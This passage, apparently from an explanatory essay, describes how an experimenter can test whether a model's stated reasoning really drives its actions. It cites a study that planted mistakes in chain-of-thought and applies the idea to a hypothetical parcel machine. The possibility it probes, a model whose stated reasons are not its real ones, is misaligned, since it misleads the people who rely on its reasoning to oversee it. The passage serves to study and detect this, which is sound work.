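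The sentence is more useful as a prediction. If the model is asking to find out whether the caller is honest, it should stop asking when it already knows, or when the answer can't affect what it does. An experimenter can also edit the text directly. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where they planted mistakes in models' reasoning and checked whether the final answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. With the parcel machine, the experimenter could replace "this caller may be a thief" with "this caller lives on the third floor and I have met her before". If the machine still asks who sent the parcel, the possibility of theft was probably not why it asked.
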